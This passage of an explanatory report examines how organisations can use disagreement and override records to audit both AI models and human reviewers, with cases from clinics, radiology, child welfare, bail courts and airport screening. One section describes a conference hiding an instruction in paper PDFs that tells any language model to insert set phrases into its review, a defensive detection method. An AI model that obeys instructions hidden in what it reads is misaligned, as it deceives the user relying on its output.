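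Penda tracked the share of visits "left in red", meaning that the tool's last check of at least one part of the visit was red. This is a looser measure than an override rate, because the clinician may not have read the alert. The tool ran silently for clinicians without access, which gave Penda a baseline. At first, both groups left 35% to 40% of visits in red. The rate later fell to 20% for clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% for the others.

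Independent physicians, who knew nothing about the tool, then rated a sample of the visits for errors. The table shows the share of visits with an error, grouped by the colour of the tool's last check.

| Part of the visit | Red | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| **History and examination** | 33.3% | 22.7% | 14.5% |
| **Tests ordered** | 29.4% | 32.5% | 30.7% |
| **Diagnosis** | 46.2% | 35.3% | 20.5% |
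| **Treatment** | 68.1% | 54.0% | 33.6% |

When clinicians left a treatment alert red, the treatment usually contained an error, which suggests that the fault lay more with the clinicians than with the model. For tests, errors were about as common after a red check as after a green one, which suggests a fault in the model or its instructions. The evidence is weak, because few visits had a red check for tests and the physicians often disagreed about what counted as an error.

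Penda found several faults by testing the tool, watching clinicians use it and asking for their opinions. Red alerts appeared too often for gaps in the patient's history, so the team adopted a more lenient threshold, mostly by rewriting the instructions and examples given to GPT-4o. Acknowledging one red alert could also trigger a check of an unfinished note, which produced another alert. In the first two weeks, about 13% of clinicians' ratings were thumbs-down, compared with 4% to 7% in later weeks. One clinician reported that the tool objected to injections even when the notes recorded that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down, a fault that would be easy to test for.

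Penda also coached clinicians and told them how their rates compared with their colleagues', so the fall in visits left in red does not measure how much the model improved. Such pressure can reduce overrides even if the model stays the same. But clinicians with the tool also made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it, so they were probably doing more than clearing alerts.

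*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial at Penda in which experts reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts. The experts rated the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases. Clinicians followed it fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. Because only 82 pieces of advice fell below the experts' top two ratings, at least 150 of the 232 that clinicians rejected outright had the experts' approval.

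The experts also judged 716 of the clinicians' 1,000 decisions unjustified. Only 195 decisions fully followed the advice, so at least 521 of the 805 partial or complete departures were unjustified. An auditor who treated each departure as a model error would have been wrong most of the time. However, expert approval of the advice does not prove that it would have helped the patient. The trial found no significant difference in treatment failure, which occurred in 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others.

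### Wrong risk scores in child welfare

A software error in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, showed how people respond when a model's output is wrong. Hotline workers there decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. A tool introduced in August 2016 gave each report a risk score from 1 to 20. If the score for the child's predicted risk of removal from home reached 18, the tool labelled an investigation mandatory, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close the case without investigating.

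Some database queries wrongly returned zero for information about the family, so workers saw incorrect scores, though many were only slightly off. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions.

Workers investigated 66% of all cases labelled mandatory and 57% of those labelled mandatory by mistake. They therefore overrode 34% of all the labels and 43% of the wrong ones. Bayes' rule shows how much an override raises the probability that a label was wrong:

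P(wrong | override) / P(wrong) = P(override | wrong) / P(override) = 0.43 / 0.34 ≈ 1.26

If 10% of the labels were wrong, about 13% of the overridden labels would be wrong. An override was therefore some evidence of a wrong label, but not enough to identify one by itself.

Workers responded more strongly when the score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. The results supported their judgement, as the county accepted for services more than half of the investigated cases whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others.

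The workers had heard the calls and could look up the families' records, which still held the correct information. They had also been trained to make these decisions without a score. A reviewer who saw only the tool's faulty inputs would have been much less likely to notice the error.

Even so, the workers corrected individual cases without discovering the software error. They saw the scores but not the inputs. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers might have noticed the error if the tool had displayed the inputs, though they might also have trusted the display and stopped checking the records. If the county had logged the inputs, an auditor could have grouped the decisions by input value. An unusually high rate of investigation among low-scoring families with zeros in their history fields would have been a strong clue to the error.

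### Faults that leave no overrides

Reviewers cannot override an error they do not notice. In Allegheny County, workers showed little sign of correcting scores that were too high, except in the highest range.

Omissions are even harder to find because there is no output to reject. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) found that alerts that fail to appear are particularly difficult to detect and that malfunctions often last a long time. At Penda, safety reports revealed three cases in which AI Consult had failed to suggest a safer course, which a search through unheeded advice would not have found. One patient received a drug that is unsafe in the first three months of pregnancy, a clinician missed another patient's positive test for a stomach infection, and a child was wrongly diagnosed with a peptic ulcer.

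Override comments are therefore only one of several ways to find faults. Aaron and colleagues mention an earlier collection of 68 alert malfunctions from US healthcare institutions. Override comments had revealed five of them, while user reports, through help desks and similar channels, were the most common source. Partners also monitors how often each alert appears and tracks changes to the alert's logic and medical codes. A sudden drop in how often an alert appears can expose one that has stopped working, but an alert that has never worked produces neither a drop nor a comment. To find that fault, someone has to run the system on cases that should trigger the alert.

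## Checking the reviewers: mistakes, inattention and misconduct

Auditors can also use disagreement records to find reviewers who make honest mistakes, stop paying attention or decide dishonestly. Honest mistakes are the easiest to find, because an auditor can check them case by case without forming a view of the reviewer.

### Missed diagnoses

Chekmeyan and colleagues designed their check of urgent CT scans to catch oversights, so it flagged a negative report only if nobody had opened the AI's positive result. The AI looked for bleeding in the skull, broken bones in the neck and blood clots in the lungs, and it marked 12,412 scans as positive. The check flagged 46 reports and emailed the flags to a quality team. Of the 26 reports that had missed a diagnosis, staff corrected 85% within 24 hours of the radiologist signing them.

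The list was short because it left out every case in which a radiologist had looked at the AI's finding and rejected it. Some of those rejections were probably wrong too, so we can learn about oversights from the 26 misses but very little about errors of judgement.

Topff and colleagues set no such condition for the Dutch chest X-rays, which is why they had 5,289 flags to sort through. Many of the 35 confirmed misses were small. Twelve of the 25 nodules measured less than a centimetre, and none of the six lung collapses was extensive. The hospitals rejected another 12 supposed misses, seven of them because the finding was not clearly there. In a study by Cavallo and colleagues, cited by Topff and colleagues, the software looked only for unreported lung nodules larger than 6 mm on emergency CT scans. It flagged 50 scans, and radiologists amended 34 of the reports.

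| Check | Scans | Flags | Confirmed misses | Flags per miss | Misses per 10,000 scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Urgent CT, AI result unopened** | 111,674 | 46 | 26 | 1.8 | 2 |
| **Emergency CT, larger nodules only** | 19,246 | 50 | 34 | 1.5 | 18 |
| **Chest X-ray, any mismatch** | 25,104 | 5,289 | 35 | 151 | 14 |

The X-ray check raised about a hundred times as many flags per confirmed miss as the other two. But the vendor's radiologist went through all 5,289 flags in under five hours, which is less than nine minutes for each confirmed miss. That seems a small amount of time to spend finding a possible cancer, provided that the radiologist, at about three seconds per flag, did not wrongly dismiss many of them. A hospital with no one to sort the flags would be better off with a narrow trigger.

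The figures in the last column can't be used to rank the radiologists, because each check looked for different things and defined a miss differently. Topff and colleagues counted only findings that could affect the patient's outcome. They cite a study by Hwang and colleagues in which software found relevant misses in 2.4% of 4,208 X-rays that radiologists had reported as normal. They suggest that their own stricter definition partly explains the difference between the two results. This kind of check also doesn't catch a radiologist who describes a nodule but wrongly calls it harmless, because both the report and the software's output identify a nodule.

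The largest effort to collect such comparisons is Assess-AI, a registry that the American College of Radiology (2024) launched in November 2024. According to the American College of Radiology (2026), it now covers 12 tasks, from detecting bleeding in the skull to estimating bone age. Each month, hospitals can see how often a particular program agreed with their radiologists' reports and compare that rate with the national one.

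The registry is meant to check the software, using the radiologist's report as a stand-in for the truth, but the radiologists could also cause a fall in agreement. It stores patient and physician identifiers as codes. The *Assess AI Report User Guide* explains that a hospital can match these codes to real people inside its own network and read the disputed cases. The College's 2026 announcement gives no count of the software or radiologist errors that hospitals have found this way.

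### Patterns across one person's cases

An auditor can learn little about a radiologist from a single miss, but might learn more from a run of them. Carey (2026), in *ECR*, reports that the British radiologist Hugh Harvey discussed this at the European Congress of Radiology. He argued that if everyone in a department keeps disagreeing with the AI, the AI is at fault, but if only one radiologist does, the problem may lie with that radiologist. This is a reasonable place to start, though that radiologist could also be the best reader in the department or the one who gets the hardest scans.

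A reviewer who almost never disagrees with the model may be approving its outputs without reading them. Or they may have an easy queue and a good model, or too few cases for a disagreement to have come up. In a department that overrides 4% of outputs, an ordinary reviewer has a 13% chance of overriding none in 50 cases, but only about a 1 in 3,500 chance in 200. If a reviewer has overridden none after 200 cases, it is worth looking at how long they spend on each one.

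Blind judgements can also help show whether a reviewer is deferring to the model or copying it. If a reviewer agrees with the model 92% of the time when judging blind but 99% of the time after seeing its output, the output is probably influencing the reviewer. If the supposedly blind answers repeat the model's errors, the reviewer may have found a way to copy them. This is good evidence only if the reviewer shares more of those errors than colleagues do on the same cases, because hard cases can mislead anyone. Matching correct answers are not evidence of copying, since two competent judges should often agree.

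Overrides that favour particular clients are more worrying. A loan officer might repeatedly approve applicants whom the model rejects, most of them from the same broker. The broker may be paying the officer, or the broker may specialise in self-employed people, whose income the model assesses poorly, and the officer has learned to correct for this. The bank can check whether these loans default more often than other overridden loans, and whether colleagues make the same exceptions for the same broker. EU banking rules already require some banks to analyse overrides separately for each person who makes them.

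A gap between racial groups needs the same care, because it can appear across an organisation without any one reviewer treating the groups differently. Albright (2023) found that lenient bail recommendations widened the gap between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores, and traced this to differences in how far judges followed the recommendations. This could happen, for example, if the judges who ignore lenient recommendations work in places where more defendants are Black. An auditor therefore has to compare groups within each judge's cases as well as across the whole court. The gap matters to defendants in either case, but uneven compliance and a prejudiced judge need different remedies.

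Disagreements can also look random. Adjudicators side with the reviewer about as often as chance would predict, and the reviewer gives different answers when shown the same case again. Carelessness or exhaustion would produce this pattern, but so would a vague rule or a batch of blurred images. If careful colleagues contradict themselves just as often on those cases, the problem lies in the rule or the material rather than the reviewer.

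### Adjusting for case mix and chance

Before comparing reviewers, an auditor has to allow for differences in the cases they were given. The usual method is to work out how many overrides an average colleague would have made on the same cases. Suppose the department overrides 2% of routine outputs and 20% of difficult ones, and two reviewers have each made 30 overrides in 500 cases.

| | Routine cases | Difficult cases | Expected overrides | Actual overrides |
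|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer A** | 400 | 100 | 8 + 20 = 28 | 30 |
| **Reviewer B** | 480 | 20 | 9.6 + 4 = 13.6 | 30 |

Reviewers A and B both have an override rate of 6%, but A's rate is about what was expected, while B overrides more than twice as often as expected. The adjustment only accounts for differences recorded in the log. It can also hide misconduct if the reviewer controls the categories. A loan officer who labels every favoured client "exceptional circumstances" will look normal once the auditor adjusts for exceptional circumstances, so the categories should come from information recorded before the reviewer started on the case. Assigning cases at random is better than any adjustment, because over many cases it gives reviewers a similar mix.

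Chance is the other source of unfairness. A *funnel plot* is a chart with one dot per reviewer, showing the number of cases along the bottom and the override rate up the side. Around the average rate *p*, the auditor draws limits at

*p* ± *z*√[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*]

where *n* is the number of cases and *z* is 1.96 for limits that should contain 95% of ordinary reviewers, or 3.09 for limits that should contain 99.8%. The limits are wide on the left and narrow towards the right, which gives the plot its name. For an average override rate of 10%, they are roughly as follows.

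| Cases reviewed | 95% limits | 99.8% limits |
|---|---|---|
| **50** | 2% to 18% | 0% to 23% |
| **200** | 6% to 14% | 3% to 17% |
| **1,000** | 8% to 12% | 7% to 13% |

A rate of 16% is unremarkable after 50 cases but very unusual after 1,000. Even if 400 reviewers all had the same underlying rate, about 20 would fall outside the 95% limits by chance, and about one outside the 99.8% limits. Reviewers also differ a little in temperament and training, so more will fall outside than the formula predicts, and the auditor can widen the limits to allow for this.

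The Assess-AI dashboard compares each hospital's rate of agreement with a 95% confidence interval for the national rate. This interval is too narrow for judging small hospitals, because it reflects the uncertainty in the national figure, which shrinks as more hospitals join. With 100,000 scans nationally and 95% agreement, it would run from about 94.9% to 95.1%. A hospital with 200 scans and the same underlying rate would usually fall outside it, because one scan changes the hospital's rate by half a percentage point. Funnel limits based on that hospital's volume would run from about 92% to 98%.

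*Shrinkage* deals with small samples by pulling each reviewer's rate towards the group's average, and pulling hardest where there are few cases. A simple version is

adjusted rate = *w* × own rate + (1 − *w*) × group rate, with *w* = *n*/(*n* + *k*)

Here *k* is the number of cases at which the reviewer's own record and the group's average count equally. The auditor estimates it from how much reviewers differ beyond what chance would produce. If the group rate is 10% and *k* is 100, a reviewer with 6 overrides in 20 cases has a raw rate of 30% but an adjusted rate of about 13%. A reviewer with 150 overrides in 500 cases has the same raw rate but an adjusted rate of about 27%. The adjustment protects newcomers from false alarms, but it also makes dishonest newcomers harder to detect.

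### Judges who override risk scores

The best evidence on which reviewers override well comes from bail decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 62 judges in a large US city who decided whether to release defendants before trial. By law, the judges could consider only the risk that a defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again. A scoring tool estimated that risk and recommended release or detention. Across 37,855 cases, the judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain, or 18% overall.

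Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate, because simply counting the released defendants who missed court or were rearrested would be unfair to lenient judges, who release riskier people. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 16 of them miss court or are rearrested. If releasing the 80 defendants with the lowest risk scores would have led to only 14 such cases, the judge's overrides made the decisions less accurate.

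Some of those 80 were in jail, so the selective labels problem arises here too. The researchers could address it because the court's rota assigned defendants to judges almost at random. For defendants below a given score, they plotted each judge's release rate against the rate of misconduct among those released, then extended the trend to a hypothetical judge who would release all of them. Without using the random assignment, they could have concluded only that between 0% and 98% of the judges did worse than the tool.

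An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the tool when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. On average, the overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%.

Judges who were good at overriding the tool did so about as often as judges who were bad at it, so a funnel plot of override rates would not have distinguished them. The defendants in these cases also had similar recorded characteristics. The two groups seem to have differed in how they used information that the tool ignored. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became more likely to jail low-risk defendants after hearing the case of another defendant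 who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

These results depend on the judges pursuing only the aim the law allows. A judge who cares more about violent crime than missed hearings might look unskilled but simply have different priorities. Angelova and colleagues got similar results when they repeated the analysis for different kinds of misconduct and groups of defendants, so differing priorities probably aren't the main explanation.

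They also warn that their estimates for individual judges are generally too imprecise to show how well each one performs. The judges had about 600 cases each on average, assigned almost at random, and outcomes were available for most of the cases. Few organisations have data that good, but many will try to rank their reviewers anyway. The study supports the conclusion that overriding the tool made that court's decisions less accurate on average, but it does not establish which judges need retraining.

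A high override rate may be more revealing in other jobs. Angelova and colleagues cite research by Hoffman, Kahn and Li in which hiring managers who often overrode a recommendation hired worse employees. They also cite Finkelstein and colleagues, who found that doctors and their close relatives followed medication guidelines less often than other people, perhaps because they knew more. So an organisation has to check outcomes to learn what frequent overriding means among its own staff.

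### What a flag can justify

Suppose an organisation has 400 reviewers, of whom four are dishonest. It has a statistical test that flags 90% of dishonest reviewers and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones, which would be impressive for a test based on patterns of disagreement. The expected results are:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dishonest** | 3.6 | 0.4 | 4 |
| **Honest** | 19.8 | 376.2 | 396 |
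| **Total** | 23.4 | 376.6 | 400 |

Of about 23 people flagged, fewer than four are dishonest. The test is useful because a flag raises the probability that someone is dishonest from 1% to 15%. But anyone who treated a flag as proof would accuse about five honest people for every dishonest one.

Searching for favouritism makes the problem of false alarms worse. A bank that compares how 400 loan officers each treat 50 brokers is making 20,000 comparisons, and a 5% false-positive rate would produce about 1,000 false alarms.

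A second test can help a lot if it is independent of the first. Applied to the 23 flagged reviewers, another test with the same error rates would flag about four, of whom three would be dishonest. Tests are not independent if they share a cause of error. For example, an honest specialist might override often, take a long time and get most of the work from one source, and all three indicators would flag them only because they handle unusual cases.

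A flag therefore justifies reading more of the reviewer's cases. The adjudicator should receive them without names and mixed with colleagues' cases, including some from reviewers whom the test did not flag. This makes the comparison fair and means that being checked is not in itself an accusation. If the errors are real, the next step is to ask the reviewer for an explanation and look for an ordinary cause such as workload. Suspending someone or reporting them to a regulator requires evidence about that person's conduct, such as a payment, a message or a set of decisions that nobody can defend. At the radiology congress that Carey covered, some people in the audience worried that a recorded disagreement could be used against a radiologist, and skipping these steps would justify that worry.

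### Seeded cases

An organisation can test attention more directly with a *seeded case*, a case with a known answer placed secretly in a reviewer's queue. Because the answer is known, the organisation doesn't need to wait for an outcome or call in an adjudicator. A seeded case can catch a reviewer who approves everything only if the model output shown with it is wrong, since a reviewer could approve a correct output without checking it.

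Airport security has used the method on a large scale. *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, describes software that adds fictional guns and explosives to X-ray images of real passengers' bags. Managers check each screener's results monthly, and anyone who finds less than a target share of the fictional items must take more training. The Transportation Security Administration, which employs the screeners, also reviews the fictional images. It may replace an image that nearly every screener spots, and it checks whether images that screeners often miss are unrealistically hard.

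In 2013, nearly 14% of airports sent in no results from the scheme, partly because the software did not work on some new machines. TSA headquarters had no process for identifying the airports that had not reported, so it could not be sure that weak screeners were getting the training. GAO recommended that TSA fix the reporting, and later recorded that it had done so.

A separate programme shows how hard it can be to keep tests secret. Local TSA staff arranged for people to carry prohibited items through checkpoints about 6,500 times a year. When an outside contractor ran the same tests at 40 airports, screeners did worse than in the local tests. Initial results suggested that screeners had been recognising some of the local tests, as officials had suspected. At seven of the ten airports GAO contacted, officials said they had trouble finding testers the screeners did not know. An AI company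 that seeds its moderators' queues would face a similar problem if the planted posts looked older or cleaner than real ones, or if moderators warned each other in a group chat. The government keeps the airport scores secret, so the report is better evidence of how seeding goes wrong than of how much it improves detection.

The number of seeded cases also matters. Suppose attentive reviewers catch 80% of them, inattentive ones catch 20%, and the organisation flags anyone who misses at least half. With ten seeded cases each, it would flag about 99% of inattentive reviewers and 3% of attentive ones, or roughly 13 out of 400 attentive reviewers. With 20 cases each, it would wrongly flag about one of the 400, but they would have to do 8,000 extra readings in total. That is practical for social media posts that take a few seconds to read, but hard to justify for CT scans. A hospital could spread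 the readings over a year, or give seeded cases only to reviewers whom other evidence has already flagged.

Seeded cases test attention and skill, but they are much less effective at detecting corruption. A bribed loan officer can handle every seeded application correctly and still approve a real one from the person who paid the bribe.

### Evidence of misconduct

It is hard to find well-documented cases in which a disagreement record first exposed a dishonest reviewer. In the clearest recent case of large-scale rule-breaking by reviewers, a hidden test exposed them without any use of their disagreement rates.

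*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how ICML, a large machine-learning conference, tested whether peer reviewers who had agreed not to use language models were using them. The organisers added an instruction, invisible to human readers, to the PDF of every submitted paper. It told any language model to include two particular phrases in its review. The organisers drew the phrases for each paper at random from a list of 170,000, so the chance of picking any given pair was below one in ten billion. A person then checked every review that the test flagged.

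The test caught 795 reviews by 506 people. The organisers deleted those reviews, rejected 497 papers linked to 398 of the reviewers, and removed 51 people who had used a model in more than half of their reviews. They could impose these penalties because, unlike with a test that wrongly flags 5% of honest people, they put the probability of wrongly flagging even one review at 0.0001. They made no judgement about anyone's intentions. The method probably caught only careless reviewers, because it was publicly known for most of the review period and a reviewer could defeat it by rewriting the text.

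One critic, Atito, told The Transmitter (2026) that hidden tests are a "poor mechanism" that puts too much blame on reviewers for wider problems in peer review. Nihar Shah, who led the ICML effort, replied that the approach is workable and that researchers had strongly supported it.

A record of decisions can miss misconduct, as a baseball case shows. Cameras track each pitch in Major League Baseball, so the league can compare an umpire's calls with a measured strike zone. In February 2025 it confirmed the firing of an umpire over its gambling rules and the deletion of messages relevant to its investigation. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), the umpire was among the highest rated at judging the strike zone, and the case began with a report from a betting company. The league found no evidence that he bet on baseball or manipulated a game, though a friend had placed 141 baseball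 bets.

The umpire had worked eight of the games that the friend bet on. MLB Trade Rumors (2025) reports that investigators found no pattern suggesting that the bets had influenced his calls. An accuracy rating had given the league no reason to suspect a breach of its gambling rules, but investigators could later use his calls to check whether the breach had affected the games. Eight games is a small sample, so they could have missed a small bias.

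Override rates can also miss bribery in an office. A loan officer who overrides 100 of 1,000 recommendations and takes bribes to override five more has an override rate of 10.5%, well inside the funnel limits. A more careful officer would alter the applicant's stated income before it reached the model. The model's recommendation would then match the officer's decision, leaving no disagreement to find. Investigators with a tip can look for the five decisions, but they would struggle to identify them from the override rate alone.

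Using disagreement to select people for investigation is therefore mostly a proposal. US bank examiners compared approved and rejected applicants to find unequal treatment, but the existence of this method does not show how often it worked. *Boundary of Discretion in Sentencing* proposes something similar for Chinese judges, using a statistical benchmark built from other judges' sentences. It analysed nearly 50,000 criminal judgments from Beijing and found that the identity of the judge explained 5% to 11% of the variation in sentences. Most judges stayed close to the collective pattern. A few clearly departed from it, and fewer still did so for several types of crime. The study recommends paying most attention to that last group, which is sensible because one unusual set of cases is less likely to explain departures across several types of crime. But sentences alone do not distinguish a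 corrupt judge from a harsh one.

Some Chinese courts use a version of this. The Diplomat's *Why Are Chinese Courts Turning to AI?* (2019) describes software that compares a judgment with similar past cases and warns the judge's superiors if it differs too much. Judges who used such systems complained that the "similar" cases were often not similar enough to be useful. Luo (2026), in *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity*, reports that judges now have to justify a deviation to court leaders before they can proceed, and argues that this discourages independent reasoning. The requirement would also make the record less useful to auditors, because judges who expect trouble for disagreeing will go along with the software even when they think it is wrong. The record would then show agreement in the cases where a judge's objection would have been most useful.

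## Detecting change over time

Very different causes can change the disagreement rate by the same amount, so comparing this year's rate with last year's doesn't by itself tell an auditor why it changed. If judges depart from their software's recommendations less often, the software may have improved, or the judges may only be avoiding the trouble of justifying their disagreement.

### Why the rate moves

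Disagreements with reviewers can shift because the model has changed. *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), guidance from the UK's Royal College of Radiologists, describes an update to a program that counts and measures lung nodules on CT scans. In an audit of scans analysed by both versions, the versions disagreed on the number of nodules in 80% of cases, and in about 20% of patients they measured a nodule differently enough to change the follow-up. Even radiologists who read scans as they always had would have disagreed with the new version on different scans than with the old one.

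The incoming cases can also change while the model stays the same. In another example from the Royal College of Radiologists, a breast-screening site upgraded the software on its mammography system, which altered the contrast and processing of the images. The AI's recall rate, the share of examinations it marked for further tests, tripled to nearly 50%. Staff solved the problem by setting a new threshold for the upgraded system.

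Reviewers change too. A radiologist may learn that a program often mistakes a certain blur for a blood clot and start rejecting those findings, which raises the override rate. The rate falls if the radiologist learns that the program's faint findings usually turn out to be real, stops checking the program's findings, or gets a new screen that requires an extra click to disagree. The policy can also change. If a platform exempts museum exhibits from its ban on weapons instructions, moderators will start overriding a model that still applies the old wording.

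For a yes-or-no question, let *e* be the model's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that reviewers catch, and *f* the share of its correct outputs that they wrongly override. Then

override rate = *ec* + (1 − *e*)*f*

Updates and new kinds of cases mostly affect *e*, though harder cases can also affect *c* and *f*. Learning, inattention and screen design affect *c* and *f*. The log provides only one number, which is not enough to determine all three.

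A steady override rate can hide two changes that cancel out. Suppose a model is wrong in 50 of every 1,000 cases, and reviewers catch 40 of those errors and never override a correct output. The override rate is 4%. A bad update then doubles the errors to 100, while the reviewers, who have grown used to the model, catch 40% of errors instead of 80%. The override rate is still 4%, but 60 errors now get past the reviewers instead of 10.

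### Five years of lung scans

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) examines how the rate of disagreement between radiologists and an AI detector changed in a large US hospital system. The study covers 117,063 scans for suspected pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lungs, which 389 radiologists interpreted between 2012 and 2024. Eight sites introduced the detector between August 2019 and July 2022. When it finds a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the radiologist's queue and shows an orange alert. The researchers used software to extract the radiologists' diagnoses from their reports, and had both the radiologist's and the AI's answers for 53,880 scans.

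In the first year, radiologists rejected about 30% of the AI's positive findings. By the second year they rejected about 12%, and the rate then roughly levelled off. When the AI found no clot, radiologists diagnosed one in 2% to 3% of those scans throughout. The AI marked only about 11% of scans as positive, so a single overall disagreement rate would have fallen only from about 5% to 3%, making the change look much smaller. Disagreements with a model's positive and negative answers are therefore worth charting separately.

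A change in the mix of patients explains little of the fall. Emergency patients made up 56% of scans before the AI was introduced and 75% afterwards, but radiologists rejected 15.9% of positive findings in emergency patients and 17.2% in others. Even a complete switch to emergency patients would have changed the rate by only about a percentage point, and the emergency scans alone show the same fall.

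Other explanations for the fall are harder to dismiss. The vendor improved the interface during the study, linking it more closely to the queue and the image viewer. The yearly figures weight each site equally and count years from the first rollout, when only three large sites had the AI, so sites that joined later may account for part of the fall. Staff also changed. The average radiologist in the AI period read these scans in only about 20 separate months, so many of those working in the second year may not have been there in the first.

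The radiologists' rejection rates varied widely. In the first year, the most sceptical 5% rejected about 65% or more of the positive findings. That threshold fell to about 30% by year two and rose to about 50% by year five, while the median radiologist's rate fell from about 20% to zero. Women rejected 11.6% on average and men 18.0%. Years of experience made no clear difference.

Chance probably accounts for some of this spread. The median radiologist read 5.4 of these scans a month, enough for about seven positive findings a year. A radiologist with a true rejection rate of 16% would reject none of the seven about 30% of the time, and three or more about 9% of the time. The comparison between men and women also gives each radiologist equal weight, however few scans they read.

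Follow-up scans might have shown whether the radiologist or the AI was right, but there were too few. Of 35,896 patients, 1,375 had another scan within 30 days. The percentages that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues report imply that radiologists had rejected the AI's positive finding on the first scan in only 26 of these patients. On the second scan, the radiologist and the AI agreed that 17 of the 26 had no clot and that eight had one. In the remaining patient, only the radiologist found a clot. Eight out of 26 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 50%, and some of those eight clots may have formed after the first scan.

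In another 48 patients, only the radiologist had found a clot on the first scan. On the second scan, neither the radiologist nor the AI found one in 26 of these patients, only the radiologist did in 15, and both did in seven. Treatment may have dissolved the clots in the 26, so they can't be counted as false alarms by the radiologists. Even when both the radiologist and the AI had found a clot on the first scan, both found one again in only 36% of follow-up scans.

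### Learning or automation bias

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues consider two main explanations for the fall. Radiologists may have learned from patient outcomes that the AI's positive findings were usually right, or they may have developed automation bias and checked the findings less carefully. The researchers add that hospitals may encourage agreement with the AI to reduce missed diagnoses and possible liability.

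An invented example shows why the override rate fits both explanations. Suppose 15 of every 100 positive findings are false.

| | All findings rejected | False findings rejected | Real clots rejected | False findings accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Year one** | 30 | 12 | 18 | 3 |
| **Year two, after learning** | 12 | 12 | 0 | 3 |
| **Year two, with automation bias** | 12 | 5 | 7 | 10 |

To distinguish automation bias from other explanations, the hospital would need reference answers for a random sample of each year's accepted and rejected findings. If automation bias were the cause, reviewers would be accepting more false findings. The overall rate of diagnosis can't reveal this, because accepting 18 more of every 100 positive findings would raise it by about two percentage points, and it already varied between 7% and 14% from month to month.

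The hospital could also have radiologists read a sample of scans without seeing the AI's answer. If they still disagreed with 30% of its positive findings, the fall to 12% would come from seeing the answer, not from a change in how radiologists read scans. The hospital would still need reference answers for these scans to find out whether radiologists were right to trust the AI.

Following the same radiologists over several years would also help. Those who had learned the AI's weaknesses should keep rejecting the kinds of finding it gets wrong, whereas those who had stopped checking would accept them too. Newcomers have had no time to learn from their own cases, so if they rejected only 12% of findings from their first week onward, the cause would more likely be the new interface, pressure from the hospital or advice from colleagues.

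The study has some data on attention, but not by year. The software recorded when a radiologist moved the pointer over an alert's image. Radiologists who did this for about 26% of alerts rejected 9% of positive findings. Those who did it for about 8% of alerts rejected 19%, as did those who did it for about 45%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the least engaged radiologists ignored the tool and the most engaged looked closely enough to find reasons to reject its findings. If so, the same override rate can come from very different amounts of checking.

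*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute) gives some reason to doubt the more optimistic explanation. It reports that physicians struggled to learn from evidence that contradicted an AI's suggestions. Reviewers can also err in the opposite direction. *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for healthcare facilities, describes confirmation bias as favouring the AI's conclusion when it matches the clinician's first impression and dismissing it when it doesn't. Because confirmation bias raises the override rate and automation bias lowers it, a department with a lot of both could still have an ordinary rate.

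### Doctors and a failing model

The lung study could not establish how often the AI was wrong. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) controlled the error rate by making an AI system fail on purpose. They recruited 48 people, whom they call physicians, though 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with AI advice.

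The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. In fact its advice was right for 90% of the first ten sounds, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the ten after that and none of the last ten. Half the participants saw the advice before answering. The others answered first, then saw the advice and could change their answer.

The participants' average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Afterwards, only six of the 48 (12.5%) volunteered that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 (37.5%) said they had noticed.

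Judging before seeing the AI's advice did not help. In the last block, participants who judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice first. With 24 people in each group, this is weak evidence that judging first does harm, but the result does not support relying on it as a safeguard. As the AI got worse, people's initial answers did not become significantly less accurate, but their confidence in those answers fell. They may have responded to the bad advice partly by doubting themselves.

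These results suggest that counting overrides is a somewhat better way to detect a failing model than expecting reviewers to report it. The AI was wrong about every sound in the last block, so every correct answer was an override, and the override rate was 58%. In the first block, the AI was wrong about one sound in ten, and participants' accuracy of 81% implies an override rate between 9% and 29%. The rate therefore at least doubled, and someone monitoring the overall rate could have raised the alarm even though few participants noticed a change.

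The override rate still understated the failure, because participants accepted 42% of the wrong advice in the last block. The blind answers would have given a stronger warning. The AI was always wrong in that block, and the blind answers were more accurate than the final ones, so they differed from the AI's advice more often. An organisation that collects blind judgements should therefore compare them directly with the model's output, as well as counting how often reviewers override it.

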